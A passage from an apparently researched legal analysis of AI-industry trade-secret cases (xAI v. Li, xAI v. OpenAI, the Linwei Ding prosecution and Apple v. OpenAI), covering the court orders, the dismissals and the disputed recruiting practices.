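She then barred him from using the old devices and accounts, from keeping, using or disclosing xAI's confidential information, and from destroying files, emails or messages that might be evidence. His confidentiality agreement counted know-how as confidential information, so the ban also covered facts he remembered, though xAI could hardly enforce that part.

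The order also barred Li from any role related to generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that all the confidential information in his possession had been deleted, or until the order expired. This came close to the DTSA's limit on orders that keep people out of jobs, but xAI had evidence of threatened misappropriation in its account of the upload and the admission. Li could still have taken a job at OpenAI unrelated to generative AI, but the company has few such jobs for a researcher who trains models.

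Lin also barred Li from communicating about generative AI with any officer, employee, supplier, consultant or customer of a competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion. This was the broadest term in the order and the easiest to break by accident. Read literally, it stopped him from discussing chatbots with a friend who paid for ChatGPT.

Finally, Lin let xAI begin discovery at once. Li had seven days to produce documents and answer written questions under oath, and ten days to sit for a deposition, where xAI's lawyers could question him in person. xAI urgently needed to know whether the files had gone anywhere else, and in an ordinary lawsuit it might have waited months to ask. The order would expire on the evening of October 7, the day of a preliminary injunction hearing, unless Lin or the parties extended it.

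### The lost job and the criminal inquiry

OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer after the order, according to Beck Reed Riden. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed a month later in xAI's separate suit against it, pointed out that xAI did not allege that Li transferred the source code to OpenAI. The motion also denied that Li had given the interview presentation in which xAI says he revealed secrets.

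The withdrawal gave xAI more than Lin had ordered. Under the order, Li would have been free to join OpenAI once xAI had confirmed the deletion, and he would have brought everything he had learned in 17 months of work on Grok, including tacit knowledge that no examiner could delete. A California court would not have kept him out merely because of what he knew. By withdrawing, OpenAI lost Li's lawful skills as well as any chance of seeing the files. The withdrawal also weakened xAI's suit against OpenAI, because xAI could not argue that Li had used its secrets in a job he never began. Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026).

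By the time of the September hearing, Li also faced a criminal inquiry. His lawyer told Lin that parts of the order could conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which protects people, even in civil lawsuits, from having to give evidence that could help convict them. For instance, if Li listed the accounts where he had kept xAI's files, he would confirm that he had the files and controlled the accounts, and prosecutors might use the list. The lawyer also warned that Li might need access to electronics that had been seized.

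Lin gave Li one day to identify the parts of the order that he refused to obey on this ground. He could object to surrendering his devices, passwords and information, and to the early discovery. She saw no apparent conflict between this ground and the bans on using the files, working on generative AI for a competitor, or discussing it with one. Both sides then had until September 8 to argue whether she should compel him to comply despite his objections.

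The inquiry therefore made the civil case harder for both sides. xAI most wanted to know where its files had gone, and Li now had a good reason not to say. But if he stayed silent and withheld his passwords, xAI could not confirm that he no longer had the files, and he could not work in his field for a competitor while the order was in force. A judge in a civil case may also draw unfavourable conclusions from a refusal to answer, which a criminal court may not do.

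The order of September 2, 2025, appears to be the last ruling in xAI v. Li to have attracted public attention, and no criminal charge against Li seems to have become public by December 2026. The parties may have extended the order, settled the case or stopped pursuing it, and prosecutors do not usually announce that they have dropped an inquiry. Unless a court has since ruled on it, xAI's account of the copying remains an allegation untested at trial.

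### What xAI's safeguards did and did not do

xAI lists a good many precautions in its complaint. It checks the backgrounds of employees who may see its data, trains them in handling it and encrypts company devices. It uses a US government standard, NIST 800-171, as its baseline for internal security, and it complies with SOC 2 Type II, a standard under which auditors examine whether a company's controls work over a period of time. It also has every new employee sign a confidentiality agreement.

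These precautions will probably help xAI meet the trade-secret test of reasonable measures, but most of them could not have stopped Li. Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop from a stranger, but Li was a legitimate user who had already logged in. A background check does little to predict what someone will do 17 months later, with $7 million and an offer from a competitor.

xAI ran security software designed to detect and prevent the removal of data. The software did not block the upload, and xAI does not mention any alarm that day. xAI found the copying later, in a routine review of the software's logs, which Li evidently had not deleted. The review took place 17 days after the alleged copying and ten days after Li's last day at work. Google took much longer in Levandowski's case, where an engineer found the downloads some ten months after he made them. xAI's review came eight days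 before Li was due at OpenAI, in time to keep him out of the job but after the files had left the company.

xAI had a better opportunity when Li resigned. The upload was then three days old, and he would remain an employee for four more days. If someone had checked his recent transfers that week, xAI could have confronted him before he left and before he had any reason to change a password. It relied on the exit certificate, and now complains that his false statements led it to let him go without further investigation. The certificate supports a fraud claim. As a security measure it was weak, because an engineer who has taken files on purpose will probably sign it anyway.

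Li's access to the whole technology stack also increased what he could take. Larger labs can limit each employee to the secrets their work requires, a practice known as compartmentalisation. That would have been difficult at xAI in early 2024, when about 20 engineers were building everything. The company might have narrowed his access as it grew, though this would probably have slowed his work.

By the time Lin ordered Li to surrender his accounts, the files had been outside xAI's control for 39 days, according to xAI. Li could have made another copy in minutes, and even a thorough search of every account he disclosed could not have ruled that out. xAI could have confirmed only that it had deleted the copies it found.

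### Criminal prosecution as a second route

A lab can also report a theft to the police. Investigators can search a suspect's home and seize his devices without his cooperation, and the threat of prison may worry an engineer who could afford to pay damages. However, the lab does not control the case, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. One example is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who took files about AI.

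Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material concerned the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large AI models and included chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Google alerted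 the FBI, and on January 6, 2024, officers broke down his front door, The Wire China reports.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out that August because the evidence on this point was too weak. He upheld the theft convictions, although the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026). Chhabria also fined him $2,500 according to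 Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Almost 32 months passed between the search of Ding's home and his sentencing. A lab that wants to keep a training recipe out of a competitor's next model needs a court order within days, like the one xAI obtained against Li, so it will usually have to sue even if prosecutors are interested. But prosecutors can bring charges over how someone gathered information without proving that any of it was a trade secret. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, reports that Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations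 in an OpenAI meeting room used by executives. He has been in custody since October 9, 2026, and his trial will begin on January 20, 2027.

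## xAI v. OpenAI: when a hiring lab is liable

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025, less than four weeks after it sued Li. It could make a case against Li by showing what he did with its files. OpenAI would be liable only if it had encouraged the copying, or had itself wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used what xAI's employees took. Judge Lin, who also had the case against Li, dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June. Both times she ruled before xAI could look at OpenAI's internal records.

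### The eight employees

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI alleged that OpenAI had chosen them for their access to secrets about Grok and xAI's data centres. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026), which covers Lin's first ruling, shows that the allegations against the eight differ widely.

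| Employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded the entire source code to a personal cloud account; gave OpenAI a presentation on his work | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and other files to a personal device | Any sign that he used them at OpenAI |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on personal devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party | Any sign that OpenAI received it |
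| One employee | Tried to open an internal document about data centres after starting at OpenAI | The attempt failed |
| A senior finance executive | Knew xAI's data centre secrets and took a related job at OpenAI | Any sign that he used them there |
| Two employees | Left xAI for OpenAI | Any wrongdoing at all |

Fraiture was the only one of the eight who, on xAI's account, both copied source code and went on to work at OpenAI. xAI said that on July 31, just after accepting OpenAI's offer, he used AirDrop to send the code from his company laptop to his own device. He also allegedly took a recording of a staff meeting at which Musk discussed future products and commercial contracts. But OpenAI pointed out in its motion to dismiss that xAI's original complaint also alleged that he deleted the code during his garden leave, when xAI still employed him but he could not yet work elsewhere. If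 xAI was right about the deletion, he no longer had the code when he started at OpenAI on September 2, though he may have remembered some of it.

The same OpenAI recruiter wrote to both Fraiture and Li on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On July 24 she told Li that she had sent him a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage folder, and he allegedly uploaded the source code the next day. *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) reports that she also sent Li the message "nw!" four hours after he downloaded the code. xAI took this to mean "no way!", an excited reaction to getting the code, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries". Lin found that even on xAI's reading, the message did not show that OpenAI had asked for the files or opened them.

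### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded on October 2, 2025, with the motion to dismiss and a separate answer that addressed each paragraph of the complaint. In the answer, OpenAI (2025) said that people were leaving xAI because of Musk's management, the workload and doubts about the company's future. It listed four senior people who had recently resigned without joining OpenAI, including xAI's general counsel and a founder who had led its engineering teams. It added that xAI hires in the same way, since several of xAI's founders came from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

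These points make an ordinary explanation for the departures more likely, but they don't show whether anyone took secrets along. OpenAI's explanation of the cloud link is more useful. It says the link led to a folder of recruiting documents, such as information about benefits, and that Li had no permission to upload anything to it. OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails and the folder's contents in its answer. If OpenAI's account is right, the code cannot have reached it through the link.

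xAI also treated the size of the job offers as evidence that OpenAI was paying for theft. OpenAI replied that xAI had itself offered both engineers millions of dollars in cash and shares. To infer a payment for secrets, it argued, one would have to know that OpenAI had offered more than the engineers were worth without them. Hardly anyone could work that out. A hiring lab pays for everything an engineer can contribute, and her salary does not separate her skill from the facts she has promised to keep quiet.

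The two companies also disagreed about the finance executive. xAI complained that he had called its data centre operations the company's "secret sauce". OpenAI noted that he was talking about the data centre team in the words xAI quoted. If so, he valued a group of people most, and California law lets a competitor hire them. OpenAI said that it had no contact with him until several weeks after he left xAI, and that he left because he objected to unlawful activity there. He made the same accusation in a separate arbitration claim.

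OpenAI requires new employees to agree not to bring in or use confidential information from earlier employers. This promise has the same weakness as xAI's exit certificate. OpenAI also said that before the suit its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI exactly what was missing, so that they could check whether any of it had reached OpenAI, and that xAI never replied. xAI could have supplied file names even if it was reluctant to describe its secrets to a competitor.

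OpenAI's most direct denial was that Li's alleged presentation in a July 13 job interview ever took place. It promised in its motion that discovery would prove this. Since OpenAI won before discovery, neither company has had to prove its version.

### The ruling of February 2026

xAI amended its complaint once in October 2025, and OpenAI moved to dismiss the new version too. Lin gave the parties her tentative view on January 30, a few days before the hearing. She was inclined to side with OpenAI. Of the claim that an employee had copied source code shortly after accepting OpenAI's offer, she wrote, "That is a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). At the hearing, xAI asked her to consider the "whole gestalt" of its allegations, Law360 reported, instead of taking the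 employees one at a time.

In her order of February 24, she rejected the claims both individually and together. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. xAI could have connected OpenAI to the copying in three ways, but she found its allegations insufficient for each.

The most obvious way for xAI to hold OpenAI liable was to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets. xAI had no specific facts to support this, only the claim that its former employees had taken the secrets to OpenAI.

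xAI could also have shown inducement, meaning that OpenAI told or encouraged the employees to take its secrets. Lin accepted that several of them had taken confidential information at about the same time, and that two had been in touch with the same recruiter on an encrypted app while they were copying files and considering a move. She held that this was not enough without some sign that OpenAI had encouraged them. An engineer who plans to take files has his own reasons to do so just before he leaves, and a recruiter will naturally be writing to him in the same weeks.

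xAI's remaining theory was vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026), this failed because the employees were not yet working for OpenAI when they allegedly took the material, and xAI offered no evidence that they used it after they joined. Lin also worried that holding a company responsible for what recruits did before they arrived, without any claim that the company used the material, would expose it to a lawsuit whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files.

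An earlier decision by Lin shows what allegations might have satisfied her. In July 2025 she let Flexport, a freight company, pursue a claim against Freightmate AI, a new competitor. OpenAI contrasts the two cases in its motion. Flexport alleged that a former employee still had its files, that Freightmate was launching products at an "incredible" speed, and that one product worked much like the stolen source code. xAI alleged nothing similar about any OpenAI model.

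Lin added that xAI might well have claims against "a couple of" its former employees. She gave xAI until March 17 to file an amended complaint against OpenAI.

xAI asked her to pause the case for six months instead, so that it could collect evidence through other litigation and use it in the new complaint. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin refused on March 9. She said that a plaintiff must investigate its claims before it sues, and that if xAI lacked the necessary facts in September, it should not have sued OpenAI then.

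### The interview presentation

xAI met the March deadline with a much narrower complaint. It dropped its unfair competition claim and concentrated on Li's interview, the one occasion when, on its account, an employee had passed secrets directly to OpenAI. For the purposes of the motion, Lin had to assume that the interview had gone as xAI described it.

xAI now had Li's slides. It said that ten of them contained information about how it trained its models:

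- Slide 2 gave details of xAI's training recipes and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training.
- Slide 3 covered the sources of problems in post-training.
- Slides 5 to 7 described xAI's experience with different recipes and which methods had given the best results.
- Slides 8 to 10 described its experience with different training methods, including specific features of its internal training.
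- Slide 13 explained how it trained models to behave in certain ways.
- Slide 14 described problems it had found in its own model training.

If the slides were as detailed as this suggests, they might have been worth more to OpenAI than the source code. OpenAI's engineers have their own code and would have had to adapt xAI's to different systems. But if a method had worked on Grok 4, they could have tried it on their own models within days. Slides 3 and 14 would also have offered negative know-how, since they concerned what had gone wrong.

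Lin dismissed the new complaint in an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, dated June 15, 2026. She began with inducement. xAI said that OpenAI had pursued Li because he was a senior engineer in charge of reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4, areas in which OpenAI was behind. Li had described this work to OpenAI's head of research, and OpenAI had arranged for him to meet the leaders of its own teams in both areas. OpenAI usually asks candidates to present an earlier project, and engineers normally cover technical aspects. xAI concluded that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was asking Li about xAI's techniques.

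Lin replied that asking a candidate about his past work is a routine part of hiring. xAI argued that asking for a technical presentation on a competitor's proprietary methods is different. Lin accepted that it might be, but xAI had alleged only that OpenAI asked about "technical aspects" of a project. An engineer can discuss those without giving away secrets, for example by explaining how he tracked down a fault in a training run or describing a method that other labs have already published.

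xAI also argued that OpenAI should have stopped considering Li once he had revealed secrets, and that by continuing it had encouraged him to take more. Lin said this could count as inducement only if OpenAI knew or should have known that he had revealed trade secrets.

### What the interviewers could have known

xAI argued that the interviewers must have known. They worked on post-training or reinforcement learning themselves, had probably signed confidentiality agreements of their own, and would have understood the value of what Li was telling them. An xAI engineer had confirmed that the slides disclosed several secrets.

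Lin found this insufficient because she could not tell how much detail Li had gone into. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint. It alleged that Li had shared their contents either on screen or in speech, without specifying which. The xAI engineer could recognise his own company's secrets, but someone at OpenAI might not know which of those methods xAI kept secret.

The front page of the slides was marked "confidential material". Lin reasoned that this would prove OpenAI's knowledge only if Li had shown the page or read the words aloud, and he might have used the slides only as notes. The interviewers would also have needed to understand that the information was confidential to xAI, but the label could have referred to Li's own non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI about the recruitment. Finally, they would have needed to realise that the material was a trade secret and not merely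 sensitive company information. xAI had offered no facts to rule out the innocent explanation on any of these points.

Lin compared the case with Genentech v. JHL Biotech, a dispute between two drug developers. The defendant in that case had allegedly received a technical report that carried Genentech's name, was marked confidential and internal only, and warned against showing it to others. Li's label did not name xAI, and xAI did not claim that he had asked the interviewers to keep anything confidential. The slides mentioned xAI and Grok in several places, but Lin gave this no weight because OpenAI had asked a current xAI employee to talk about his work.

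Her second step is the least convincing. Li's agreement with OpenAI might explain why he would keep the interview quiet, but that would be an odd reason to print a warning on slides about Grok's training. Her point about the missing detail is much stronger. The meaning of the warning hardly matters if the slides contained only general remarks that any expert could have made.

xAI's last argument on this issue relied on Li's silence. In another lawsuit he had invoked the Fifth Amendment and refused to say whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. xAI asked Lin to infer that he had. She answered that even if he had shared them, this would not show that OpenAI knew what it was hearing.

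### Why hearing a secret is not acquiring it

Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave a separate reason for dismissing the claim. xAI had alleged only that OpenAI passively received trade secrets, which would not have been enough even if OpenAI had known that Li was revealing them.

Li's presentation could not count as disclosure or use by OpenAI, so xAI had to show acquisition, the only other form of misappropriation under the DTSA. Lin read "acquisition" as requiring active conduct. She relied partly on Silvaco v. Intel, the California decision on mere possession, which interpreted the same wording in state law. The Silvaco court reasoned that people do not ordinarily acquire something inadvertently, and that the legislature would have written "receive" if it had meant to cover inadvertent receipt.

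xAI cited a federal appeals decision, JustMed v. Byce, which had interpreted "acquisition" under Idaho's law with a dictionary definition that included coming into possession of something. Lin said that this definition did not settle whether possession had to result from active conduct.

OpenAI may not have been passive in the alleged interview, since it deliberately requested a presentation, set a time and sent specialists to listen. Lin would presumably reply that OpenAI was seeking an account of Li's work, and that nothing suggested it was seeking secrets. On that view, acquisition depends on what the listener was trying to learn, which a plaintiff can seldom know without seeing the listener's messages.

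### What a lab can learn from an interview

Under this ruling, a lab can hear part of a rival's training recipe in an interview without being liable. Suppose a candidate mentions that her current employer got its best results when a third of the text in the last stage of training was code. The interviewers asked only about her work, so they did not induce her to reveal this ratio. They may not know that it is secret, and hearing it does not count as acquiring it. Her employer can sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, but it has no claim against the lab merely because the interviewers heard the ratio.

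The lab may still be liable if it uses the ratio once it has reason to know that she broke a duty of secrecy. Her employer could give it that reason in a warning letter. But a letter that names the ratio reveals the secret to anyone at the lab who had missed it, and a vaguer letter may not make clear which information the lab must avoid.

A candidate can also pass on know-how in an interview without ever taking the job. OpenAI withdrew Li's offer, but if he did give the presentation, its engineers still knew whatever he had told them.

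The withdrawal followed xAI's restraining order against Li, so xAI had helped remove the basis for claiming that OpenAI used his files. Beck Reed Riden explains that an early order against an employee can undermine a later claim against the new employer. Tishler calls this a tension that plaintiffs should consider when they decide what to ask for first.

xAI seems to have had no sensible alternative to seeking the order. To preserve a claim that OpenAI had used the files, it would have had to let Li start work there while he might still have them. If the order kept the source code from OpenAI, xAI lost a lawsuit over a harm it had prevented. The order could not undo what Li had allegedly said in July, which is why xAI's final complaint depended so heavily on a single interview.

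### Whether xAI could have found the evidence

Tishler supported the February ruling's basic principle, telling Belanger that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". Two of the eight employees in the case had only changed jobs. If a wave of departures and a few copied files were enough to support a claim against the new employer, a lab that lost several engineers could demand to search a competitor's records because of what those engineers did before they arrived. Judges can restrict who sees such records, but the search would still be expensive. The competitor might then avoid hiring from that lab, and engineers who had taken nothing would lose some of the freedom to move that California law gives them.

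The main objection is that xAI could not get the evidence it needed. Its lawyers argued at the February hearing that they would not have proof of OpenAI's encouragement until discovery, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI would have the recruiter's other messages, the interviewers' notes and their reports on Li. In June, Lin quoted an appeals decision that requires a plaintiff to offer facts "tending to exclude" an innocent explanation when its allegations fit that explanation equally well. A plaintiff that has seen only its own evidence will rarely have such facts. A lab whose recruiters asked candidates for secrets by phone might therefore win dismissal as easily as one whose recruiters behaved properly.

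The objection is weaker in xAI's case than in many others. Lin's main difficulty in June was that she could not tell how detailed the slides were, and xAI had them. xAI could have asked to file them under seal, so that the judge and OpenAI's lawyers, but not the public, could read them. It might still have lost, since the slides could not show what Li said aloud or what the interviewers understood.

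xAI was also in no hurry as far as the law was concerned. The DTSA allows three years to sue after an owner discovers a misappropriation or should have discovered it. xAI could have pursued Li first, used that case to seek documents from OpenAI as an outside party, and sued OpenAI later if it found something. Li's refusal to answer would have made this slower, but his silence did not prevent xAI from asking OpenAI for its recruiting records. Because xAI sued early and has now lost without permission to amend, it probably cannot bring the same claims again if better evidence appears, unless it wins on appeal.

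### The appeal and the legal fees

xAI is appealing to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). On July 13, within hours of xAI's notice of appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports. It said that the case should never have been filed. Neither the appeal nor the request for fees appears to have led to a public ruling by early December 2026.

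OpenAI will probably need more than its two victories to recover its legal fees. The DTSA lets a judge award fees against a plaintiff that brought its claim in bad faith, but courts apply different tests for bad faith. In a 2025 review of the decisions, which Tishler cites, Judge Liman in New York concluded that most courts require both an improper motive and a claim with no reasonable basis. He refused to award fees over a claim that was weak but arguable. OpenAI can point to Lin's remark that xAI should have investigated before suing. xAI can answer that it had some reason for suspicion, because two engineers bound for OpenAI had allegedly copied its source code within a week of each other.

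On appeal, the Ninth Circuit could decide whether acquiring a secret requires active conduct, and JustMed supports xAI's position on that question. But to revive the suit, xAI would also have to persuade the court that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that Li was telling them trade secrets.

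## Apple v. OpenAI: a claim that recruiting itself was used to collect secrets

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, less than four weeks after Judge Lin had dismissed xAI's suit for the second time. Lin had found that xAI's complaints contained almost nothing about OpenAI's own conduct. Apple's complaint is largely about that conduct: what OpenAI's hardware chief asked candidates in interviews, what he told them to bring, and what advice OpenAI gave them on how to leave Apple.

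OpenAI is developing consumer devices and has staffed the project largely with people from Apple. Tang Yew Tan spent 24 years at Apple and ran product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. In 2024 he and other former Apple executives founded the hardware company io Products. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying io for about $6.5 billion, and Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple counts more than 400 of its former employees at OpenAI in its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). It sued two of them, Tan and an electrical engineer named Chang Liu, together with io and OpenAI. The claims are misappropriation under the DTSA and, against the two men, breach of their confidentiality agreements.

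The figure of 400 proves little by itself, because California lets OpenAI hire as many Apple engineers as it can attract. Apple concedes in its complaint that some of these engineers will inevitably know its secrets.

### Liu's access after he left

Liu worked at Apple for eight years and left for OpenAI on January 22, 2026. Apple says he kept a company laptop and did not respond when it tried to schedule an exit interview. Around February 9, he allegedly discovered that a fault in Apple's login system still gave him access to the network storage where its engineers keep project files. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, who still worked at Apple.

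According to Apple, he downloaded dozens of files over the next few weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI. One was a compilation of more than 1,000 pages about his own and his colleagues' work. Another was a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards, including which faults each piece of test equipment can find.

Peng joined OpenAI in April. Apple says she kept Liu up to date on its current projects and its choice of suppliers until then. He allegedly told her how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team" and which confidential material to study before her OpenAI interview, since an earlier candidate had "fumbled" Tan's questions about an unreleased product. He also allegedly asked her to switch to LINE, a messaging app where Apple could not see their messages.

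Apple can quote these conversations because some of them took place on its own computers. It also found messages from Tan on devices it had issued to the people he was recruiting. xAI's lawyers had told Lin that OpenAI held any proof of encouragement. Apple had some proof of that kind, partly by luck, because candidates had read OpenAI's messages on their work laptops. An employer would not find such messages if a candidate used only her own phone.

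### What OpenAI allegedly asked candidates to bring

Apple makes four main allegations about recruiting, and they differ in strength.

OpenAI told candidates to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides about recent work, and to cover how they chose components and dealt with suppliers. This resembles the presentation that OpenAI allegedly requested from xAI's engineer, Xuechen Li, and Lin considered such a request a routine part of hiring. OpenAI also asked Apple's engineers for prototypes and "CAD/design artifacts" (computer-aided design material). Engineers would find it much harder to avoid disclosing something confidential when supplying these than when describing a project.

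Tan and his colleagues asked candidates to bring "Actual parts" for "show and tell", such as batteries, circuit boards and housings in different colours. One candidate was surprised, because he had not known that people could take such things from the office. Apple does not say in the complaint whether the parts came from products already on sale. Reverse engineering is lawful, so a battery from a released iPhone may reveal little that OpenAI could not have learned by buying the phone and opening it. A housing from an unreleased phone could reveal details that OpenAI could not have learned that way.

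Tan also allegedly used Apple's internal code name for an unannounced product to ask a candidate, "What's the plan[?]" If the quotation is accurate and complete, this is probably the most damaging allegation about the interviews. Asking how a candidate solved a problem may only be a test of her skill, but asking about Apple's product plans doesn't test skill, and Tan must have known that Apple kept this plan secret. Apple also says that another employee began downloading files on a confidential project a few hours before an interview in which Tan asked about that project. The complaint does not quote any candidate's answer, though, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted to learn than of what it did learn.

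Apple's last allegation is that Tan had an Apple document, marked "Need to Know", that explains to managers how the company checks departing employees, and that he and his colleagues passed it to recruits who had not yet resigned. Apple also alleges that OpenAI advised recruits not to name their next employer, so that Apple would not walk them out at once, and to tell OpenAI "asap" if Apple asked them to sign anything. People commonly keep a new job quiet so that they will be paid for their notice period. But recruits who stay for those two weeks also keep their access to Apple's files, and those who have read the document know what Apple's security staff will look for.

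### The suppliers

Apple also accuses OpenAI of obtaining secrets from companies that work for Apple. It says OpenAI or io had one of these companies carry out a secret multi-step metal-finishing process after misleading it into believing Apple had given permission. OpenAI allegedly approached a second supplier, which works on power and batteries, with questions that only an Apple insider would have known to ask.

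If Apple can prove the first of these claims, it will not need to show that a file from an engineer's laptop was used in an OpenAI design. OpenAI itself would have used the process, and the partner could testify about who ordered the work and what they said.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered on August 3 in a public post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which it supported with emails and text messages. It called the suit careless and said it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets.

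Apple says in the complaint that it wrote to OpenAI in February about its concerns and never got a response. OpenAI first replies that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, confused two surnames, wrote to the wrong person and then claimed to have had a phone call with OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, that never took place. The emails confirm that there was no such call. Gross explained the next day that he had spoken to a former Apple employee named Wang and had accidentally sent his thanks to Chang.

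On other points, the emails support OpenAI less than its summary suggests. Gross said only his second message was misdirected. He had addressed the first, sent 13 minutes earlier, to Chang, with a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI who had kept confidential information. OpenAI also says Apple told it that it was "resolving any issues", but in the email those words describe Wang's offer to cooperate. However, the attached letter's file name suggests that Gross had written it to Wang, which fits OpenAI's claim that nobody raised the lawsuit's specific allegations in February. The dispute matters because a clear warning would have given OpenAI reason to know that its recruits might be using Apple's secrets.

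OpenAI's second point is that Apple employees kept asking Liu for help, and the published messages support this. In late January a former colleague was still copying files from Liu's personal iCloud account, with his permission, and asked him about a decision on an upcoming product because "you are the best". The colleague asked for more technical help in February and March. When Liu answered in a group conversation on March 5, another participant called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

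These messages make Apple look lax, and they could innocently explain some of Liu's contact with its files. OpenAI adds that Apple often fails to cut off people who leave, so they keep access to files without wanting it or even knowing about it. That does not fit the message to Peng, in which Liu had noticed his access and found it funny. Requests from one colleague also do not explain why he would download dozens of documents.

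OpenAI's only comment about Tan was that he had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. Its post did not address the code names, the parts, the exit advice or the metal finishing.

On August 6, OpenAI made public its motion to dismiss. In court it has argued that Apple is trying to stop employees from leaving for a competitor and is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Lin accepted a similar argument in xAI's case. The argument works well against the request for slides and less well against the alleged question about an unannounced product. It does not apply to the claims about Liu's downloads or the supplier, because neither involves an interview.

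### The simulation and the missing evidence

Also on August 3, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). That month, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI dismissed the accusations about other employees as vague.

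Apple produced more specific evidence on August 31, according to a MacRumors report quoted in *Apple's New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026). In March, two months after he left Apple, Liu allegedly downloaded an Apple circuit schematic and ran it through LTspice, a circuit simulator. He then told people that he had done so for development work on power conversion. Apple found out because the Mac mini he had used later synchronised with the laptop he had kept from Apple.

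Apple also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. It said others at OpenAI had been well aware of Liu's continued access, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that Apple was using its own "sloppy procedures" to blame others. Carelessness by Apple could help OpenAI if it meant Apple had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. But the law does not require perfect security, and a login fault does not entitle a former employee to use what he finds.

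Tsai says that there seems to be a lot of evidence against Liu, but that Apple is suing OpenAI. xAI had the same problem with Li, but Liu was already on OpenAI's payroll when he allegedly downloaded the schematic and ran the simulation. If the simulation was part of his job, OpenAI may be vicariously liable even if no manager asked for it.

### The October orders

The case went to Judge Edward Davila, who had granted WeRide its injunction in 2019. On October 13 he ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over some evidence ahead of the normal schedule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes what he granted and refused:

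- The defendants had 14 days to produce the guides, scripts and presentations they used in interviewing Apple candidates for hardware jobs, and Liu's LINE conversations with Peng since January 1. They had five days for anything they had already collected, such as copies of devices.
- Apple could question Liu, Tan and Peng under oath, as well as representatives of OpenAI and io.
- Apple could not yet have all of OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Davila left those to ordinary discovery.
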